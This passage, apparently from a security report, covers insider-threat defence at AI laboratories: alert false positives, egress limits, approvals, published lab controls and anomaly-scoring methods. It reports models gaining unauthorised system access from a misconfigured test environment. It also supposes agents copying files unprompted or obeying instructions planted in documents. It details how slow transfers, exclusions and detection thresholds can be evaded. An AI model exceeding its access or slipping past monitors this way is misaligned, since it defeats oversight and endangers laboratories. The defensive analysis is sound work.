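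Grouping is less useful against a slow thief. The average employee at this laboratory sets off about 62 false alerts a year. An otherwise average thief whose eight real alerts are spread over the year sets off about 70, and many honest colleagues with busy overnight scripts will set off more.

Alerts can also catch problems other than theft. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors a company's AI agent sessions and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers. The reviewers judged 49% of these to be false alarms. Another 34% were real problems, most often exposed credentials such as passwords, and the remaining 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mainly the company's own security testing. The share of false alarms is much lower than in the imaginary laboratory, and the base rate probably explains much of the difference, because exposed credentials are fairly common and deliberate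 theft is not. The false alarms came largely from complicated sessions, such as those where an agent analysed a large codebase, and an AI laboratory would have many of these.

Summary scores can mislead people buying a detector because they can hide its false positive rate. *F*₁, a popular score, combines precision and recall into one number. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of how well language models find insiders in synthetic company records, gave two models the same *F*₁ of 0.80 for their final verdicts. In the earlier step of choosing whom to investigate, one model had a false positive rate of 2.1% and picked out three people, while the other had a rate of 81.3% and picked out 41. At a laboratory with 2,000 honest employees, the first rate would mean investigating 42 innocent people, and the second 1,626.

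### What happens to the people who receive the alerts

No AI laboratory is known to have published how many alerts its staff monitoring raises or how many are false. The NCSA study is the closest substitute because it covers thousands of researchers who share large computers and work with outside partners. But its alerts come from software that looks for network attacks, so it does not measure data loss prevention.

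NCSA has a security team of nine. Its network software raised an average of 134,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020. Between December 2020 and July 2022, when an automatic system blocked the sources of many alerts, the average was 25,000 a day. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of these later alerts as benign triggers and 27% as failed attacks, and could not determine the cause of another 24%. Only 1,114 of the 14.4 million later alerts, about 0.01%, came from successful attacks.

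Even that figure is inflated, because a single attack on a database server produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two successful attacks produced 13, or about one in 1.1 million alerts. An attack that triggers many alerts can therefore make a monitoring system look much better than it would be against one that triggers few.

Despite their huge number, network alerts failed to reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. The missed attacks included some in which the intruder took only a little data, such as login details or meeting notes. The account owner or someone else noticed these instead. Such misses are a bigger problem than false alarms for a laboratory that wants to protect algorithmic insights, which can be just as small.

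Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, the teams that review an organisation's alerts. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. The "99%" in the paper's title comes from one analyst's remark rather than a measurement, and the researchers attribute most of these false positives to benign triggers. The study used a convenience sample recruited through senior staff.

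In 2013 hackers stole credit card data from the American retailer Target, even though a new detection tool had found the malware. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but they cannot show that earlier false alarms were the reason. It is also unclear whether false alarms played a part at xAI, whose complaint does not explain why the record of Li's copying went unread for 17 days.

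An experiment can isolate the effect of false alarms better than interviews can. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) analysed results from 51 volunteers at an American university, who each judged 50 simulated alarms. Each alarm concerned a user who had logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

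Both groups recognised most of the real alarms, with no statistically significant difference between them. But the group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and only 33% of the alarms its median participant passed on for investigation were real, compared with 80% in the other group. One participant said they had passed on extra alarms to avoid missing a threat.

The experiment is weak evidence that false alarms waste time but do not cause people to miss thefts. It lasted under an hour, and even in the harder condition 7 of the 50 alarms were real. At the imaginary laboratory, one alert in 15,600 is real on average, so an investigator checking 500 a day would typically go more than six weeks between real alerts. The paper also cites earlier research in which people missed more threats when 99% of the signals were false.

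Security professionals also misjudge alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms to 12 employees of the security operations centre that had received them. The employees judged correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. If investigators at the imaginary laboratory were wrong about 17% of false alerts, they would open 85 needless investigations of colleagues every day. This figure is a rough extrapolation from 12 people, but human review has its own false positive rate, so the base-rate argument applies to it too.

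Software can help by putting the most suspicious alerts first. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight datasets. In one, just six rules raised 15,060 alerts in a week on a real company's network. The method gives an alert a higher score if, for example, its type is rare or several different rules fire on the same machine within a short time. On average across the datasets, a real alert had a 92% chance of ranking above a false one, compared with 72% when the researchers ranked alerts by rule severity.

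If the method worked equally well at the imaginary laboratory, an average real alert on the day of a theft would rank below about 40 of the 500 false ones, instead of 250 with no ranking. This improvement may not carry over, though, because the attacks in the datasets were simulated, mostly on test networks, and because an outside attacker who breaks in and explores is likely to set off several different rules, while an employee copying a file they are allowed to open may set off only one.

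The wider research has the same limitation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of AI methods for screening alerts, only a small subset of which tested a method in a working security operation. The review still describes the base-rate problem as a primary driver of alert fatigue, a quarter of a century after Axelsson's paper.

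Analysts who cannot keep up with alerts often add an exclusion, which makes a rule ignore a particular circumstance. This is usually sensible, for example when an overnight script raises 90 alerts a month, but the exclusion may stay in place after the script is no longer used.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) measured how long exclusions last in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Across nine years and 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions remain in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the only protection against a particular technique, so maintainers do not seem to have reviewed the riskiest ones first.

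Private companies may be tidier than a public project, but they have the same incentives. The person who adds an exclusion immediately sees fewer false alarms, while nobody is responsible for removing it, and doing so requires working out why it was added. Some exclusions are also much riskier than others. Of those that depended on a file's name or location, 64.1% relied on details that a user without special privileges could control. An insider has that control, and may know about the exclusion because their own work prompted it.

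## Mapping sensitive files and limiting how they can leave

A laboratory can avoid many false alarms by drawing a boundary around the systems that hold sensitive files, letting researchers move data freely inside it, and allowing data to cross it only by a few known routes. Copying a 14-terabyte checkpoint between two clusters inside the boundary then needs no alert at any hour.

Suppose the imaginary laboratory rearranges its systems so that only 2,000 of its 100,000 daily data movements cross the boundary, and checks only those, with the same false positive rate of 0.5%:

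2,000 × 0.005 = 10 false alerts a day

That is down from 500, and one person spending ten minutes on each can check them all in under two hours. If the year's one thief still sets off eight real alerts, about one alert in 310 is real, compared with one in 15,600 before. The estimate is probably a little optimistic, because traffic to other companies varies more than copying between a laboratory's own machines, and that may raise the false positive rate at the boundary.

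The laboratory classifies its files and lists the routes by which data legitimately leaves. It then closes all other routes and assigns each remaining one an owner and an expected volume of data.

### Classifying the files

One training run can save 2,160 checkpoints in 90 days, which is too many to label by hand. It is easier to classify storage areas and let each file inherit its area's class. A new checkpoint is then protected as soon as it is written, whereas a fingerprint works only after someone registers the file.

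A simple scheme might have four classes: weights and checkpoints of unreleased models; algorithmic insights, such as training recipes and design documents; ordinary internal code; and public material, such as Kimi K3. The public class is meant to prevent false alarms about copies of public models.

Weights are the easiest class to map, but there are often more copies than people expect. Backups, evaluation copies and old checkpoints accumulate, and any cloud platform that runs the model needs a copy too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as well as Anthropic's own service. Versions of Claude for national security work run on Amazon's classified clouds. The map also goes out of date. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing power from providers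 whose security varies.

Insights are much harder to map because people write them down in many places. A team can lock the folder that holds a training recipe and forget that it sends experiment logs containing the same settings to an outside charting service every night. A practical method is to trace one important insight through the code, the design document, the chat channel and the logs. Whoever does this should record how much damage a leak would do and which controls could prevent it.

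If half the company's documents are in the most restricted class, researchers will spend much of their time requesting access, and the people who grant it will stop reading the requests.

### Listing the routes out and closing the rest

The list of routes can start from a few weeks of outbound traffic records, which will probably show some routes that no one remembers setting up. Anthropic found that limiting outbound traffic forced it to understand how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to incidents.

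Once the laboratory has a list of approved destinations, it can block traffic to all others. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026. A list of forbidden destinations would not block services that the security team has not heard of.

Blocking outside connections by default breaks some legitimate work. A training script may download a software package every time it starts, and a researcher may learn this only when her overnight job fails. The usual remedy is an internal mirror, which keeps copies of public packages, datasets and models inside the boundary. A mirror also saves time, because one person can download a model such as Kimi K3 and everyone else can copy it from the mirror.

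A route that a laboratory believes is closed may also still be open. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from inside a third party's test environment. Someone had misconfigured the environment and left internet access open. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. It now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the only outside connection is to the model. An employee could use the same kind of opening, so a laboratory should regularly try to send a harmless file through each route it believes is closed.

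The table shows what the list might look like at the imaginary laboratory. The volumes are invented.

| Route | Owner | Expected volume |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment logs to a charting service | Research tools team | 5 gigabytes a day |
| Transcripts to outside evaluators | Head of evaluation partnerships | 20 gigabytes a week |
| Answers to customers | Team that runs the models | 3 terabytes a day |
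| Checkpoints to a rented cluster | Training infrastructure team | None, because the cluster is now inside the boundary |

The owner answers investigators' questions about the route. If 40 gigabytes of logs leave, an investigator who doesn't know the research can't tell whether the cause was theft or a large experiment, but the head of the research tools team can probably find out in five minutes. The owner should also close the route when the contract ends. Without an owner and an expiry date, a route is likely to stay open after it is no longer needed, as happens with exclusions in detection rules. Anthropic had such leftover exceptions in May 2025, when the first item on its list of planned improvements was to resolve and reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

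Each entry should name the laboratory's own account with a service, not just the service.

Bringing the rented cluster inside the boundary removes the largest source of alerts, but the laboratory then has to trust another company's staff and systems as much as its own. Anthropic requires outside partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protections against insiders, and approval before anyone gets access to a model deployment.

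### The arithmetic of egress limits

An egress limit caps how fast or how much data may leave a protected environment. It works on weights because they are so big. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, and network speeds are in bits, of which there are eight to a byte:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

At 1 gigabit a second: 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

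At 10 megabits a second: 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18.5 days

A thief could finish the copy in a single evening at the higher speed, but at the lower speed it would have to run unnoticed for more than two weeks.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 14 terabytes | 31 hours | 130 days |
| Weights at two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
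| Weights stored as compactly as Kimi K3's | 0.56 terabytes | 1.2 hours | 5.2 days |
| 2,000 pages of plain text | 6 megabytes | 0.05 seconds | 5 seconds |
| A 500-character description of an insight | 500 bytes | 4 millionths of a second | 0.4 thousandths of a second |

An egress limit only delays a theft, so the highest safe speed is the size of the file divided by the time the laboratory needs to notice the transfer and cut it off. xAI took 17 days to find the record of Li's alleged copying. A laboratory that slow would have to keep its limit below 11 megabits a second to protect a 2-terabyte file. If it could react within a day, it could allow 185 megabits a second with the same protection. This 17-fold increase in bandwidth for researchers is a strong reason to hire another analyst to read the logs promptly.

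Those figures assume the thief takes the weights in their usual form. If the thief takes a copy as compact as Kimi K3's, the one-day limit falls from 185 to about 52 megabits per second.

The limit also has to cover all routes together, because ten routes capped at 10 megabits a second each can carry 100 megabits a second, enough to move 2 terabytes in under two days. It makes sense to cap the total transferred as well as the speed, since even one connection running nonstop at 10 megabits a second carries 108 gigabytes a day. With a cap of 100 gigabytes a week, stealing the same 2 terabytes would take 20 weeks.

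How much a cap on outgoing data inconveniences people depends on the machine. Suppose a server that answers customers produces 5,000 tokens (short pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes each. At that rate of 20 kilobytes a second, it would take about three years to send 2 terabytes. The laboratory could cap such a server tightly without any customer noticing, but it would still have to monitor the combined output of all its servers, because a thousand of them could send 2 terabytes in 28 hours.

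Researchers need to copy large files between clusters quickly. At 10 megabits a second, the researcher who copied two checkpoints to a second cluster in one morning would need 259 days, so the second cluster has to be inside the boundary.

Anthropic considers egress limits the most experimental of its main controls. In May 2025 it called them preliminary and said it expected to eventually lower transfer speeds enough to make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed. It added that it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. As of February 2026, it still claimed only that the limits made large thefts slower and easier to detect. It has published neither the speeds nor its reaction time, so outsiders can't do the division above for Anthropic.

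Egress limits are nearly useless for documents. To make Ding's 2,000 pages also take 18.5 days to transfer, Google would have had to cap its network at 30 bits a second, or about four characters, which is roughly as fast as a decent typist. Only controls on who can open a document offer much protection.

### Controls on people, storage and devices

Even for weights, an egress limit does not help if someone can copy the file to a hard drive and carry it out. The other controls are meant to keep usable copies out of places where that is possible.

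Two-party approval requires a second person to authorise access to a sensitive resource. In the version Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs access to model weights proves their identity with a physical security key and writes down a reason. A second person has to approve the request at the time, and the access expires automatically.

When access to sensitive files is temporary and requires a written reason and a second person's approval, one stolen account or one dishonest employee is no longer enough to copy them. Fewer people have access at any moment, so there is less to monitor. Investigators can also compare the written reason with what the person did. If a researcher asked for access to find out why a model had got worse at arithmetic and then copied a different model, the mismatch is much better evidence of misuse than the size of the transfer.

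But the second person knows only what the first one tells them, and a trusted engineer with real work to do can always give a plausible reason. Approvers also get used to approving. Anthropic has seen something similar among employees, who often have to approve coding agents' commands. In its February report, Anthropic called this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost none of the commands are malicious and people stop being careful. Most users had set simple commands to go through automatically. People may take more care over access to weights than over permission to run a test, because it is a more serious request, but I still expect an approver who has seen 500 honest requests in a row to read the next one quickly.

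Most of the time lost to access approvals is spent waiting. If 200 researchers each make two requests a week, and each request takes 15 minutes to be answered and three minutes of an approver's time, they spend 100 hours a week waiting and approvers spend 20 hours responding. Overnight jobs run when no approver is awake, so engineers give them automated accounts with standing access, meaning access that never expires. An insider who can control such an account no longer needs anyone's approval. Anthropic's 2026 security effort therefore reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data.

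Restrictions on storage locations depend less on anyone's judgement. Anthropic uses the cloud providers' policy tools to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter. The rule also blocks honest researchers who want to share a model with a partner, so the laboratory needs an official way to export files, with someone responsible for answering requests quickly. If an export takes a week, people will find workarounds that are hard to tell from theft.

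Rules on software and devices limit the tools an insider can use. At Anthropic, only approved programs can run on employees' devices, and only company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights. These rules keep weights off personal laptops and block unapproved transfer programs, but an insider can still upload files through a browser, which is an approved program. The approval rule burdens researchers more than most staff, because they often try new open-source tools and each one may need approval.

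Separating projects is the main protection for insights. Each sensitive project gets its own code repository, documents, chat channels and storage, which only its members can open. If only a project's 50 members can read its files, rather than all 1,000 researchers, a leaked design has 50 possible sources instead of 1,000. Separation also makes snooping easier to spot, because the system refuses attempts to open another team's files, and refusals are rare enough to investigate. Internal AI search tools have to follow the same permissions, or an employee can ask one to summarize files they are not allowed to read, much as Alfozan allegedly asked about executives' travel.

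Separating projects probably hinders research more than any of these other controls. Two teams may spend a month on the same bug without knowing it, and researchers can't use ideas from projects they don't know about. A sensible compromise is to separate the few projects whose loss would do serious harm and leave the rest open.

### How scientific computing centres handle large transfers

Universities and national laboratories have been sending terabytes to each other for decades, and unlike AI companies they publish how they do it. Their best-known design is the Science DMZ, which engineers at ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, developed and which Eli Dart and colleagues described in a 2013 paper. (A DMZ, or demilitarised zone, is a part of a network that sits between the internal systems and the internet.)

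A Science DMZ is designed to keep large transfers fast. An ordinary firewall handles thousands of small connections from office computers and may drop data when a single enormous transfer arrives. TCP, the standard internet transfer protocol, slows down when data is lost, and over long distances even a tiny loss can cut the speed drastically. A Science DMZ therefore puts large transfers on a separate part of the network near the site's edge, where dedicated machines called data transfer nodes only send and receive files. Routers restrict which outside addresses can reach these machines, and the office computers stay behind the ordinary firewall.

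An AI laboratory can use the same arrangement to reduce false alarms. If all large legitimate transfers go from a few known machines to known partners, a large transfer from any other machine is almost always suspicious. The volume rule that was unworkable across the whole company then becomes useful on a researcher's laptop, which no longer has a good reason to send 100 gigabytes anywhere.

NIST's 2024 guidance on high-performance computing security similarly describes four zones: an access zone, where users log in and transfer data in and out; a management zone for administrators; a computing zone; and a storage zone. With this division, a centre can run slow, thorough checks in the access zone instead of the computing zone, where they would delay every calculation.

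The comparison is imperfect because scientific centres mostly want to share their data, and the Science DMZ exists to make that faster. In an AI laboratory, a transfer node that could read the model weights would give a thief a fast route for stealing them. The node should therefore be able to read only a separate export area, into which someone has to copy each file deliberately. However, AI laboratories can be much stricter than a public centre with thousands of outside users. For example, a company can refuse most of the logins from around the world that NCSA has to accept.

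### What the laboratories say they do

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights provides the most widely used yardstick. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals who attack opportunistically.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The standard operations of the most capable state agencies.
5. Those agencies' top-priority operations.

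RAND's most urgent recommendations closely match the steps above. It advises laboratories to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access, harden the interfaces through which staff use the models, and set up an insider threat programme. For the fifth level, it adds physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, and completely isolated networks for training and research. An egress limit set in software is a step in that direction, but it is weaker than a physical limit because an administrator can change it.

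Anthropic has published the most about its controls. Its February 2026 report lists ten, and according to ai.rud.is, the August report lists the same ten. The table shows how much each should hinder an insider who already has access to weights, a harder test than Anthropic designed them for.

| Control | Likely effect on an insider with access to weights |
|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow down a copy of the weights, but not a document |
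| Two-party approval | Forces the insider to give a colleague a reason |
| Storage restrictions | Block copies to storage outside the perimeter |
| Network segmentation | Keeps the insider out of systems they do not use |
| Central monitoring with anomaly detection | May raise an alert |
| Approved software only | Blocks unapproved transfer tools |
| Approved devices only | Keeps personal machines away from the weights |
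| Hardware security keys | Little, because the insider has a key |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Little, because the insider can log in again |
| Approved network locations only | Little, while the insider works from an approved location |

The last three mainly protect against outsiders who steal an employee's login. The first five provide most of the protection against insiders, but people outside Anthropic can't judge how well they work because the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls in August without identifying which six.

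Anthropic's standard excluded sophisticated insiders in both reports. The company had earlier justified this with an argument about the risk of mass misuse, but in February it said more bluntly that defending against them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. RAND puts insiders at the third of its five levels, below any state agency's targeted operation, so by that ranking they are not an exotic threat.

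Other laboratories have published less. In June 2024 OpenAI described a research environment that required approval from more than one person for access to stored weights and allowed outbound traffic only to listed destinations. The design is much like Anthropic's, and OpenAI also gave no speeds, volumes or results. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, refers to RAND's security levels and recommends the third for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and the fourth for models that could automate it. These recommendations do not show which controls Google DeepMind's staff work under. In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to restrict the most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to protect them from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, but the commercial condition gives it a great deal of discretion.

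Public evidence is better on how much effort such controls take. For its 2026 effort, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Much of this disruption came from changing systems that people already depended on, so a laboratory that sets its boundary early should face less of it.

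### The argument over access at OpenAI

OpenAI is in a public dispute over how much of that burden a company should accept. In November 2026 Reuters, in a report republished by AsiaOne, cited five people familiar with the company who described years of internal warnings, some from before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff raised their concerns with senior leaders and the board, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

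The critics mainly complained about broad access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone who could open it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on two commercial services, GitHub and Slack. The critics thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of sensitive information fairly easily.

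Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes a similar conflict over model testing. Two employees warned executives that security was inadequate, and the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. This makes the critics' account of the company's priorities more believable, though the dispute was not about what staff can open.

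OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show that this programme is working. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository contains only part of its code and no model weights. One of Reuters' five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

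The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the company's reply is strongest on weights, while the critics were mainly worried about code and research documents, which contain the algorithmic insights. A competitor can still learn how to train the next model from a repository that contains no weights. The critics were also partly describing the past, and they spoke anonymously, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem remains.

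They note that the repository was so large and confusing that it may have deterred some would-be thieves, who could not easily find what was worth taking. An AI agent can now search that much code, so a laboratory that relied on that confusion for protection has lost it. An employee who uses such an agent can find another team's best ideas without the weeks of browsing that a detector might have noticed.

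OpenAI has started to put more people on the problem. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 2 November the company announced it would bring outside researchers into a security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). OpenAI has not published how many employees can open the code and documents of its most sensitive projects.

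## Collecting logs and building detectors of unusual behaviour

Egress limits do little to protect code and documents, so a laboratory also has to monitor how people use the access they have. It needs records of what people open and copy, a way to tie each record to a person, and a way to pick out the few that an investigator should read.

### The records to collect

| Source | What to record | What it can reveal |
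|---|---|---|
| Storage | Who read or copied which file, when, and how many bytes | Someone reading checkpoints that their project does not use |
| Cluster jobs | Who submitted each job, what it read and where it wrote | A job that reads weights but does no training |
| Code hosting | Repositories opened, copied in full or refused | A full copy of code that the person has never worked on |
| Identity system | Logins, devices, access requests and the reasons given | A reason that does not match what the person then did |
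| Laptops | Uploads, copies to USB drives, direct wireless transfers | Copying like Li's, or a transfer that never crosses the company's network |
| Network | Destination and number of bytes | A large transfer to an address nobody has used before |
| Internal AI assistants | The question and the documents used to answer it | Questions like those Alfozan allegedly asked |

Each of these sources can record details that the others miss. For example, because most network connections are encrypted, a network log may show that an employee sent files to a cloud service without showing whose account received them. That detail has to come from the laptop or the cloud service.

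Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) point out in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* that the facts needed to explain odd behaviour in computer logs are often in personnel records, organisation charts and project assignments. For a laboratory, the most useful of these is probably a list of who works on which project, updated the day someone changes projects.

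Collecting these logs is slow. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took several years to make the necessary logs available to an insider detector that Google has used since 2018. In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues (2017) needed ten days to load one month of records for 5,500 people, but only seven to run their detectors. That delay is acceptable in a research project but too long for a laboratory trying to stop a departing employee from taking data.

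The logs are worth stealing, because they contain the names of secret projects and the questions that staff ask about them. Baweja and colleagues list a larger attack surface among the risks of using AI to monitor insiders. The laboratory should therefore restrict who can read the logs. It should also keep them where the people they describe cannot alter them.

### Tying each action to a person

Clusters often run many people's jobs under one shared account. If 200 researchers share an account and one of their jobs copies a checkpoint to an unfamiliar address at 2 a.m., the storage log records only the account, so investigators can't tell from that log whose job it was.

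Investigators can trace a data read to a person if every job has its own number and its own short-lived credential. For example, the storage log records that job 48213 read 2 terabytes. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, records who submitted the job and from which laptop, and the identity system records how that person logged in. If any of these records is missing, the investigator has to guess from the timing.

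When an AI agent works under an employee's login, an investigator may blame the employee for a copy the agent made without being asked. The agent's activity also distorts the baseline of what is normal for that employee. Suppose an engineer opens 40 files a day and her agent opens 2,000 a night. After a few weeks of combined records, 2,000 files looks like a normal day for her, and she could copy 1,000 by hand without getting a high anomaly score.

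A laboratory can avoid both problems by giving each agent session a separate baseline and its own identity, linked to the employee who started it. Any agents that the session starts should inherit this link. Logging the employee's instructions also helps, since they are the best evidence of whether the employee asked for the copy, the agent made it unprompted, or the agent followed someone else's instructions in a document it read.

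Insider-risk rules also need to cover AI agents. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, found that most US government definitions of insider risk refer to "a person" or to personnel, which leaves out AI models with similar access. A company policy with the same wording would leave it unclear who is responsible for an agent's actions. No AI laboratory appears to have published how it distinguishes agents' actions from people's in its logs, or how often it confuses them.

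### Scoring one person's day

The simplest useful detector scores a single measure, such as the gigabytes that a person sends out of the protected environment each day.

The detector should use the logarithm of the volume sent. For someone who usually sends 40 gigabytes a day, 80 is about as surprising as 20, because doubling and halving are equal distances on a logarithmic scale. Without the logarithm, the largest days would outweigh all the others.

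Next, it needs the person's usual level and usual variation. The median, the middle value, is safer than the average. If someone sends 30, 35, 40, 50 and 4,000 gigabytes on five days, the average is 831 but the median is still 40. For the variation, the detector takes each past day's distance from the median and finds the middle one of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The score is then:

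score = (log₁₀ of today's gigabytes − median of past log₁₀ values) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

Suppose the laboratory alerts on any score above 3.5, a common threshold, and compares this with a fixed rule that flags anything over 10 gigabytes.

| | Researcher | Finance employee |
|---|---|---|
| Median day | 40 GB (log₁₀ = 1.60) | 0.1 GB (log₁₀ = −1.00) |
| MAD | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| MAD × 1.4826 | 0.445 | 0.297 |
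| Today | 400 GB (log₁₀ = 2.60) | 4 GB (log₁₀ = 0.60) |
| Distance from median | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Score | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Alert above 3.5? | No | Yes |
| Alert from a fixed 10 GB rule? | Yes | No |

The researcher has sent ten times her usual amount, but her daily amounts vary a lot. A MAD of 0.3 means that on half of her days she sends between about 20 and 80 gigabytes. The finance employee has sent 40 times his usual amount, and his daily amounts hardly vary. If either of them should be asked about it, he should, so the fixed rule gets both wrong. He may still have a good explanation, such as a request from the auditors.

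The cut-off of 3.5 gives each person their own volume limit, about 1.4 terabytes for the researcher and 1.1 gigabytes for the finance employee. The researcher's limit is high enough to miss some copies of a large model's weights. If she copied the 2-terabyte weights of a trillion-parameter model in one day, she would score 3.8, just above the cut-off, but a copy stored as compactly as Kimi K3, at 0.56 terabytes, would score only 2.6. Scoring weekly and monthly totals as well would catch some copies spread over several days. For people who routinely move large files, though, protection has to come mainly from the boundary around the weights.

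The formula needs two adjustments. Zero has no logarithm, so engineers add a small amount, such as a megabyte, to every day's total. If more than half of someone's daily totals are identical, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the software needs a minimum value for the MAD.

### Comparing with colleagues and adding measures

A person's past behaviour is a poor baseline when everyone's work changes. Suppose the finance employee sent his 4 gigabytes in the week of the annual audit, when his colleagues sent a median of 3 gigabytes each, with the same MAD of 0.2. He would score only 0.4 compared with them.

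The two scores measure different things, and averaging them can hide a theft. Here the average is 2.9, which is below the cut-off, but it would be the same if he had taken advantage of the audit to copy the payroll. Showing investigators both scores is safer. The opposite pattern, a low score against his own past and a high one against his colleagues, could mean that he has an unusual job or that he has been stealing for a long time.

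Senator and colleagues compared each person's day with that person's other days, with everyone on the same day, and with the person's group. Ranking each day as a percentile among the same person's days gave the best results. Percentiles are easy to explain, but they don't show how far a day exceeds all the others. If 4 gigabytes would already be someone's biggest day, 4 terabytes would get the same percentile.

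Most systems use many measures. Senator's team computed more than 100, including the number of files copied to removable drives, the number of computers someone logged in to, and the ratio of web uploads to downloads. Ratios are helpful at a laboratory because they depend less on how much someone works. Other measures worth adding are outside accounts used for the first time, projects opened for the first time, and refused requests.

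Adding up all the scores counts the same event several times. One large export increases the gigabytes sent, the files sent and the number of uploads, and might score 5.4, 4.9 and 5.1, a total of 15.4. Someone else might do three unrelated unusual things: use a new outside account (4.0), open another team's folder (4.2) and move a larger volume than usual (3.8). That total is only 12.0, although the pattern is more worrying. It is better to group related measures and add only the highest score from each group. The export then scores 5.4 and the other person still scores 12.0. Facade combines a person's suspicious events in much the same way.

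### What more complicated detectors add

The scores above treat each measure separately, but some thefts stand out only when the measures are considered together. Sending 30 gigabytes, sending data to a new destination and running no cluster jobs for a day may each be normal for a researcher, but all three together may be very rare.

An isolation forest finds such combinations without anyone listing them in advance. Bilychenko, Kasianova and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a smart personnel security system using machine learning*, explain the method. The software chooses a measure at random, chooses a random value of it, and splits the records there. It keeps splitting until every record is alone, then repeats the process to build many such trees. An unusual record ends up alone after only a few splits:

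score = 2^(−average number of splits ÷ c), where c = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here n is the number of records and H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i. For 256 records, c is about 10.2. A day that takes four splits to isolate scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. Scores near 1 are suspicious and scores below 0.5 are ordinary. The method is fast, but it gives investigators little idea why a day scored highly.

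Bilychenko and colleagues also use the local outlier factor, which compares the density of records around a given record's nearest neighbours with the density around the record itself. A ratio near 1 is normal, and a much higher one means that the record is unusually isolated. This automatically compares each record with its peers, so 4 gigabytes stands out in the tight cluster of finance staff even though it is unremarkable in the company as a whole.

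An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the original from them. When trained on records of ordinary days, it makes larger errors on unusual ones, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. It can learn how measures normally relate to each other. If researchers who read a lot of data usually also run a lot of jobs, the network will make a large error on a day with heavy reading and no jobs.

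These methods ignore the order of actions unless the measures include it. Sequence models account for order by estimating the probability of each action given the ones before it. An action with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits. Opening a design document and then editing code is routine, while opening the document, compressing it and uploading it is less so. Research work has few fixed routines, however, so a lot of honest behaviour is surprising too.

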